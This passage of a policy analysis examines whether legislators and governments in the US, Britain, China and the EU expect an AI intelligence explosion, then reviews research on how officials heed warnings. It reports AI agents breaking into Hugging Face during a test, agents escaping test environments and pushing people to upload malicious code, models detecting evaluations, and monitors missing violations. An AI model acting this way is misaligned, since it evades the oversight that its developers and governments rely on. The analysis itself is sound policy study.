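Four weeks later, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) is mainly about cyber risk. Anthropic had reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched, and the members wanted a plan for checking and fixing such flaws. But the sixth of their seven requests was for a process to monitor "sudden frontier AI capability jumps" in AI R&D, as well as in hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They said a model able to develop its successor could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond".

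That is close to a description of an intelligence explosion, and it explains why one would matter to a government. The members took no position on whether it would happen. They wrote that agencies had to be able to recognise important capabilities "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", which people could sign whether or not they expected an explosion. The letter is evidence that 35 members could agree on watching for acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that any of them expected it.

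Banks went further the same day in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and four other officials, which appears in Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). He compared AI to atomic weapons and suggested that it might be imperative to reach some thresholds in its development before an adversary did. Potentially the most meaningful, he wrote, was AI that outperforms people at making breakthroughs in AI. Such systems could improve themselves rapidly, and "America must reach this threshold before the PRC" (People's Republic of China). His argument for speed follows from taking an intelligence explosion seriously and seeing it as something the US should achieve first, while Trump's advisers argue for speed on other grounds.

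He also saw it as a danger. In the same letter, he wrote that nobody has settled whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and asked how the government could assess models for automated AI R&D and loss of control. He questioned whether voluntary agreements are enough, since a company might withhold information for financial or political reasons. Banks wrote again in June, after Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he asked the government to consider that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to include that risk in its voluntary tests.

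A third letter, in August, was about models that companies had not released. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), Banks pointed out that the government can rely on tests before release for most products, but an AI model can do harm while only its developer's staff know it exists. He asked Bessent when companies expected AI to accelerate AI R&D substantially, and how the government could prepare. He evidently thinks this may happen, but he had given no odds or date of his own, and he had qualified his sentence about self-reinforcing improvement with "potentially". He is asking the administration to plan for an intelligence explosion, which is more than mentioning the possibility, but he has not said he expects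 one.

### A bill to monitor self-improving AI

On 27 August George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that is directly about recursive self-improvement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would amend the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. It has three provisions:

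- NIST's director would assess trends in AI capabilities that might contribute to scientific breakthroughs, including the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. The director would use what developers disclose, if they disclose anything, along with other information.
- NIST could not sign a memorandum of understanding to evaluate a developer's frontier model before deployment unless the memorandum required the developer to disclose, at the director's request, how far AI had carried out or assisted the research and development behind that model. The bill gives three examples of such information: a metric the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.
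- The evaluation itself would have to cover the model's ability, if any, to facilitate or conduct AI R&D autonomously.

The bill would impose no duty on developers that don't sign a memorandum. This may matter less in practice, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all submitting their top models to the government's voluntary reviews by October. The director could request metrics like Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D. But companies would disclose these metrics when a model is evaluated before deployment, and by then they may have used it in their own research for months. The bill also sets no level of automation at which anyone would have to slow down or stop. It would give the government some of the visibility that Chan and colleagues recommend, though they want reporting to be mandatory.

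The bill's sponsors did have accelerating AI capabilities in mind. Rep. George Whitesides's office said in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the government had no reliable way to track how fast AI companies' internal capabilities were accelerating, or to tell when they made "a sudden, dramatic leap". Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast people were automating research. His office presented the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

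The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act had little support in the House at first. PolicyRisk's database entry for the bill lists Harrigan as the only cosponsor and records no votes.

### Proposals for a ban

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is leading the effort with him.

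Their Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would forbid systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. The ban would last until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, including before release, which the monitoring bill mostly doesn't cover. Anyone who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

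A pause on advanced AI would prevent an intelligence explosion if it held. But Sanders argues for it because companies admit they are losing control of their technology, and a legislator could agree with him while expecting AI to reach superintelligence gradually. So although the bill is strong evidence of fear of superintelligence, it is weak evidence of any view about how quickly superintelligence will come.

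Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had signed the May letter, planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, Stan (2026) reported at the end of September in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Banks and Khanna both think self-improving AI matters enough to need special treatment by the government, but Banks wants the United States to develop it first, while Khanna wants to ban it until there are safeguards.

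These proposals came during a few weeks of unusual alarm in Congress. Early in September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Moran to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down any AI system. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. House Republican leaders did not share this urgency. They had four more days of business planned before the November elections, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend part of that time on a bill about data centres.

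Some Democrats were also unmoved. One, the party's senior member on a House committee, told Solender anonymously that the researcher was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The legislator still supported a special committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject when a committee could do it for them.

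### The Senate hearing of 30 September

At the end of September 2026, a Senate subcommittee on homeland security held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, testified that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI R&D. He put the chance that they would automate it by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AI systems, relying on the systems' own explanations while everything happened "faster and faster".

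He asked the government to intervene. He said that, by recent estimates, the two companies each used around half of their computing power for AI R&D, and that cutting this to 10%, for example, would slow the race to automate research and leave more computing power for safety work and customers. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thought the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years.

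The senators mostly discussed topics other than an intelligence explosion. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican in the chair, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that companies were not reporting all their incidents. Liability law can discourage carelessness, but courts take years and act only after someone has been harmed, so it is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion that might be over in months.

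Kokotajlo raised the prospect of AI systems in charge of making other AI systems, which led to a debate about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw the United States as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate freely in its economy. The hearing was mainly about rogue agents and cyberattacks, and the forecasts of recursive self-improvement came from the witnesses.

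### The bills after the midterms

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, but Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* found AI bills still waiting in committee afterwards. The monitoring bill had gone to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to ourcongress.app's *To amend the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* (2026). Sanders was still urging his colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but neither his bill nor Khanna's had become law. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even with Democratic majorities, a ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

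Members have made more progress on organising themselves. Whitesides, Beyer and Moran are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which would be the first group in Congress devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Outside Congress, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argued in October for a commission of legislators and private experts like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

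The proposal that deals most directly with an intelligence explosion also comes from outside Congress. In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called for a joint select committee specifically because of automated AI R&D. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the potential threat as significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. If the new Congress created a committee with a mandate to address automated AI R&D, it would be planning for the first step of an intelligence explosion. A general committee on AI would be much weaker evidence that legislators expect one, since it could spend its time on copyright or chatbots for children.

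Senior members of Congress still ask the administration mainly for action on cyber risk. On 17 November Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with a request for Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which they called the "Super Intelligence Task Force". Their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), cites unauthorised AI agents inside customers' bank accounts and old flaws that AI had found in PHP, software used by millions of websites. The senators feared that AI was finding weaknesses faster than organisations could fix them, and they wanted a national effort on cyber defence. The officials they wrote to could also have recommended that companies report how much of their research AI does.

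### Sobel's proposal in the British Parliament

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel also proposed a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers backed it, about 5% of the two Houses, but the government declined to adopt it. That percentage is close to the share of Congress that the forum study counted as taking AGI seriously, although backing a ban is a more deliberate act than making a remark that a language model later scores.

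A government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so a ban that ministers oppose has little chance of becoming law. An MP therefore risks little by backing one. Like support for Sanders's bill, such backing is evidence of fear of superintelligence rather than of any view about acceleration.

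## Do the governments of Britain, China and others expect an intelligence explosion?

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, has warned publicly about AI systems that build better AI systems, which Trump has not done. In China, the Communist Party's leading journal has printed the phrase "intelligence explosion". In the preamble to a 2024 law, the European Union mentioned AI models that train other models. All three have referred to an intelligence explosion or something close to it, but there is much less evidence that any of them expects one.

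### Burnham's "dangerous tipping point"

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham told the Commons liaison committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction", in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Self reports in *Burnham* (2026) that he used the term "recursive self-improvement" and called its approach a "dangerous tipping point".

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes Burnham's view to recent conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked both how worried they were about the pace of progress. He told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, according to *Britain's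 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham was talking about full automation, which is narrower than a loop in which AI merely helps. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, likewise reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. That definition doesn't specify how fast progress must be. Fully automated research could still slow down, and progress could accelerate sharply while people were still choosing the projects. So a warning about the tipping point is not quite a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

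The institute's staff write in the primer that automation could speed up AI progress so much that people couldn't measure new capabilities, assess the risks and test safeguards in time. But they call the pace uncertain and say there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### The letter from the AI Security Institute

Burnham read out the conclusion of a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, and he had the letter published that afternoon. In it, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, unless something changed, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. They also wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

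Another passage comes closer to describing an intelligence explosion. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that progress could now be extremely quick, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as Self quotes them. The hopeful view of 2013 depended on early signals, and Britain's testing body has now told the prime minister that he may not get them in time.

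The letter draws on several kinds of measurement. The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises many of the figures, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the figure on cyber tasks.

| What was measured | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Work by AI agents for each working day of an OpenAI researcher | Nearly six eight-hour days, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
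| Research tasks lasting several hours that OpenAI's agents finish without human help | Almost half | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D that AI leads | 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Pace at which models improve | About twice the earlier pace | METR, using internal company data |
| Time for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone to double | Under five months by February, down from eight | AISI |
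| Test runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test | 85% | AISI |

The companies supplied the data on how far AI has taken over AI research. The AI Security Institute's own figures here cover hacking skills and whether tests can be trusted. Its finding on recursive self-improvement is therefore an expert judgement based largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose. The institute did not directly measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 does list simplified AI R&D tasks among the skills it tracks, but these can show only part of what a research organisation does.

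OpenAI's figure for agent work was 3.1 days in mid-August, so it nearly doubled in about three months if the two numbers are comparable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures measure how much agent work OpenAI uses, which can grow much faster than the useful results.

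### How much METR's estimate can support

METR's figure matters most here because it is the only one in the table that addresses whether AI is speeding up AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months, and across the range it takes between about four and nine.

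METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Even the central estimate, which fits two years of progress into one, is well short of an intelligence explosion. A doubling is roughly what one would expect early in Chan and colleagues' worked example, but also what one would expect if the gains were about to run out.

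Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives reasons for caution. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a story about self-improving AI could raise its share price. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who accepts the estimate, also regretted the redactions. His extrapolation from the same study, which he called naive, put full recursive self-improvement within a year, which is further than Burnham went.

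The institute's cyber measurements are more independent, but they show only how fast models are gaining skills. The length of task that AI can handle could double in five months instead of eight because of more computing power or better training data, without AI doing any of the AI research.

### The evidence on oversight

The other half of the letter's conclusion, that people may fail to keep control, has stronger support. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people had looked at about 50 of them. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. That rose to 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

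These results would worry a government even if AI progress stayed steady. They would be more worrying if progress accelerated, because there would be less time to fix the monitoring of one generation of models before the next arrived. Burnham's statement combines the two concerns, so it is hard to tell how much of his alarm is about speed.

The institute also depends on companies to let it test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that neither company would give the institute access to its new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. By late November the institute had results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had not shut it out completely. British officials who want to know whether an intelligence explosion has begun must still ask American companies, which can refuse.

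### British ministers before November

Burnham's remarks went further than anything his ministers had said in the autumn. The government had started with a modest claim in early 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*). He was writing about loss of control in general, and repeating a warning from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

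On 7 September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made a written statement to Parliament after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described agents that exploited an unknown software flaw, coordinated in their hundreds over several days and tried to get people to upload malicious code. One of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute. Narayan stressed that all arose in testing or development, and that existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

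He wrote that it "could pose a significant risk" if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to control them, but he did not mention recursive self-improvement. Twelve weeks later de Zoete and Burnikell used almost the same comparison, but said they believed capabilities could outpace control on the current course.

The government's position on regulation had changed less. In a parliamentary exchange later in September, Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Lord Wood answered for the Foreign Office that Britain cooperated closely with its partners and chaired an international network of AI testing bodies. He also restated the domestic policy, under which existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". A hospital regulator can check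 an AI system that reads scans, but no similar regulator oversees a model that does research inside the company that built it.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Two weeks earlier Trump had ordered American agencies to use that term for all AI, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Narayan expected. He said the government took seriously the "extraordinary predictions" of AI companies and their employees, but he did not endorse any of them. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. He argued that a state needs institutions with expertise as well as laws, and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

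### Britain's plans and money

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would rest on four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
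- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could give governments some of the visibility that Chan and colleagues recommend, if the final text required companies to report how much of their research AI does. None of the four limits how far a company may automate its research or identifies who could order a halt. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government had already turned down Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, saying it was not the right approach.

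The timetable is also slow for a danger that might develop in months. G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then. If Chan and colleagues' example began in December 2026, AI software would double in quality three times before that meeting. The institute was due to publish proposals for international standards sooner, before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

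Most of the new money is for protection against attacks. The Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review. The new sum covers tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for councils, hospitals and schools. Downing Street did not break the sum down by purpose. Narayan's September statement listed £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy. It also included £115 million for two programmes, one on the biological risks of AI and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents.

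Burnham's government is spending on dangers it has already faced. The summer's incidents are enough to explain that last programme, though it would also be useful in an intelligence explosion, when someone would have to deal with agents that had escaped their developer's control. A suspected AI-enabled attack had also just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences when he announced the compact.

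### The Qiushi article

China's government publishes less about its internal disagreements than Britain's does, so outsiders study the wording of its official texts closely. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party Central Committee's journal of theory and policy, published an article that mentioned an "intelligence explosion" and a threat to human survival. Taken literally, those words go further than Burnham's.

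Readers dispute the translation. The usual Chinese equivalent of Good's term is *zhineng baozha*, and *baozha* ordinarily describes a bomb going off. A related word, *baofa*, means an outbreak or a burst, and Chinese writers often use it for a boom in a technology or a market. Translators can render either word as "explosion", so the English could refer to Good's loop or only to the rapid spread of AI products. The reference to human survival makes the first reading more plausible but not certain.

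The weight of an article in *Qiushi* also depends on who wrote it. The journal prints speeches by Xi Jinping, which officials throughout the country must study, as well as articles by ministers, provincial leaders and scholars. When it prints a scholar's article, the editors have judged the argument acceptable for Party members to read. That matters under strict censorship, but it does not make the argument government policy. One article is therefore evidence that the idea is respectable in Party circles, but much weaker evidence that Xi or the Politburo believes it.

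A serving minister's views are closer to the government's. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September 2026. But his ministry handles espionage and threats to the Party's rule, so it would be interested in powerful AI even if progress didn't accelerate.

### Loss of control in China's safety frameworks

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before the *Qiushi* article. In September 2024 a national standards committee for cybersecurity issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's list of future risks includes AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. The second version, issued in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Both versions guide companies and regulators but are not laws.

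They show that Chinese officials have considered extreme risks for at least two years. The 2024 passage describes what an uncontrolled system might do, but not how quickly AI might reach that point. Self-replication is a different danger from self-improvement, because a machine that copies itself onto other computers does not become cleverer by doing so.

China's leaders have also refused to slow development. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, with targets for 2027 and 2030 and a vision of an "intelligent society" by 2035. A government that expected AI to compress years of progress into months would have little reason to trust a ten-year schedule. The plan may only reflect a bureaucracy's habit of planning in five-year steps, but it suggests that the government expects fast, steady progress much more than an explosion.

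### Powerful but governable AI

These texts can be reconciled if Chinese officials expect AI to become very powerful and also expect to be able to govern it. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities along with new risks, and that it had to be safe, reliable and controllable. That January, Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for technology, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. On this view, safety measures allow a country to develop AI quickly. Xi's calls for AI safety at his autumn summits with Trump and the government's investment in AI both fit this view.

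The evidence for this view is mostly public statements, and a ruling party that promises stability would find it hard to admit that it might lose control of a technology. Officials may use "controllable" to express an aim, or a demand on engineers, more than a prediction. Their refusal to slow down is also poor evidence that they dismiss an intelligence explosion. They may privately doubt that AI will remain governable and still refuse, because China's best models are some months behind the American ones and a pause might make that gap permanent.

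Chinese leaders' diplomacy would reveal more about whether they expect an explosion, because they would then have a strong reason to press for limits on automated research at American companies, where an explosion would probably begin. The understanding on military AI from the November talks does not address such limits.

### The European Union, the United Nations and the middle powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an early official reference to AI that builds AI. In a recital, the part of a law that explains its purpose, legislators listed possible dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, including models that copy themselves or train other models. Models training other models is part of the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, although legislators did not suggest that progress would speed up. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice requires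 developers who sign it to assess four major risks, including loss of control.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has come closer to a forecast than Burnham, who has not given a date. In May 2025 she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "we" now expected this in 2026. Her forecast was about human-level reasoning, not self-improving AI. By the end of November 2026 an EU envoy was warning that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, The Straits Times reported. The envoy's deadline is consistent with expecting the leaders to pull away for good, but worried industrialists set similar deadlines.

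The Act is less suited to an intelligence explosion than the recital might suggest. ai-monitor argues that European regulation takes effect when a company puts a product on the market, while the most capable models spend months inside companies helping to build their successors. This somewhat understates the code of practice, under which developers should manage risks throughout a model's life. But the code has the same gap that Chan and colleagues found in existing reporting rules.

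In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, along with an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's mandate is broad enough to cover recursive self-improvement but does not require the panel to study it, and annual reports would be too infrequent to follow an intelligence explosion. The panel's creation is evidence that member states want shared scientific advice, but not that they expect such an explosion.

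Middle powers have mostly signed joint texts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a joint statement. Canada, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya signed it, but China did not. The ministers listed AI that evades human oversight, including by copying and adapting itself without permission, as a possible severe risk. Adaptation without permission is close to self-improvement, but the ministers described it as a failure of oversight and took no position on the speed of progress.

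### Placing the governments on the four grades

Britain has explicitly acknowledged that an intelligence explosion is possible, and it is closer to expecting one than any other government here. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that a sharp acceleration could begin before anyone had clear evidence of it, and the prime minister endorsed their broader conclusion before Parliament. All three used words such as "could" and "highly uncertain", and none gave odds or a date. The cabinet committee and the compact are the beginnings of a plan, but Britain has not settled who would do what if progress suddenly accelerated. Britain is acting on cyberattacks and rogue agents through its spending.

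China's official frameworks mention loss of control over AI, but China has mentioned an intelligence explosion only if the stronger translation of the *Qiushi* article is right. Its leaders' public statements and long timetables suggest that they expect powerful AI that the state can manage. China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks, but a government could make such a plan without expecting AI progress to accelerate.

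European Union law names one part of the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, and the EU's most senior official has given a year by which to expect human-level AI. The EU also has rules for developers that address loss of control, which Britain does not yet have. None of this means that the EU expects an intelligence explosion. The countries that signed the Seoul statement have named a related danger, and the UN has set up a body whose reports could name an intelligence explosion.

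## How do officials respond to evidence that contradicts their views?

Researchers, testing bodies and the heads of AI companies have warned governments that AI progress could accelerate sharply, but no government has clearly said that it expects this. The warnings may be unconvincing, but governments have also ignored warnings that turned out to be right, and historians and political scientists have tried to explain why. More recently, other researchers have run experiments on serving politicians and officials. In most of these, participants shifted their views towards what good evidence supported, though usually not by much. They did worst when the evidence contradicted a political commitment.

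### Why correct warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, studied the best-known case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo asked about other ports too, and much of the remaining intelligence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the relevant information "signals" and the rest "noise". She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals, but that they stood out only after the attack. The army's commander in Hawaii received a warning of war but took it to mean sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together for guards to watch, which made them easier to bomb.

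Officials who follow AI have a similar problem. They would see signs of a real acceleration mixed in with product launches and claims made to investors, and they would remember failed forecasts such as Good's.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into beliefs they already hold. He thought intelligent people do this too, because most information is ambiguous and nobody could function if they rebuilt their view of the world after every report. But it allows the same fact to support opposite beliefs. The similar performance of the leading AI models reassured David Sacks, but someone who expected an intelligence explosion could take it as a sign that several companies were approaching one together. Jervis also thought that contradictory information has less effect when it arrives in small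 pieces, because people can explain away each piece separately. News of AI progress reaches governments in much this way, one model at a time.

In *Warning about War* (2020), a book on forecasts of armed conflict, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone. They argue that the response depends largely on whether the receiver finds the sender credible, what else is on the receiver's agenda, and the risks of acting. The risks of acting mattered in Rwanda. In January 1994, before the genocide began that April, the commander of the UN peacekeepers there, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant who had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters refused, partly because officials feared a repeat of Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a raid in October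 1993.

Warnings about an intelligence explosion do badly on all three counts. Many of the people who know most about automated AI research work for companies that profit from attention to it, which gives sceptical officials a reason to discount their warnings. Leaders are also busy with wars, budgets and elections, and slowing AI could be very expensive. But case studies like these mostly concern failures, so they can show how a good warning fails but not how often officials reject good evidence.

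### Exponential growth

People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of such a series and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing in something closer to a straight line. Correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing.

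In Chan and colleagues' worked example of an intelligence explosion, AI software first doubles in quality after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. After 17 months, the software is about 500 times as good. Someone who assumed steady doubling every 4.5 months would expect it to be about 14 times as good by then, and someone who extended the first gain in a straight line would expect it to be about five times as good.

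Most research on this bias has studied students or members of the public, and the main experiments on how officials use evidence did not measure it. It is reasonable to guess that ministers share it. An official may also expect slow progress because they think returns to AI research are diminishing, which is a judgement about the evidence rather than an arithmetic mistake.

### Brazilian mayors and the tax letter

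The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, run with a national association of municipalities.

In the first, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores if their own municipality adopted it. They could then learn the result of a real trial by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the trial was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates. On average, the researchers found little sign of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes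 or wants.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described trials in which such letters had worked and gave the mayors a short written summary. Only 38% of those invited came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group used reminders, and attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points.

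That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are just about compatible with no effect. The average gain across everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, is only about four points. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well. They chose the letters partly because the letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless.

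### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Officials may accept evidence in general and still weigh it badly. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies.

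The participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results, which the researchers had placed two percentage points above or below each person's own estimate, and spread their probabilities again. In the simplest model of learning,

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

where k is the weight that a person gives to the new result. Someone with a k of 0 ignores it, and someone with a k of 1 adopts it outright. An ideal reasoner uses a high k when the old belief was vague and the new result is precise.

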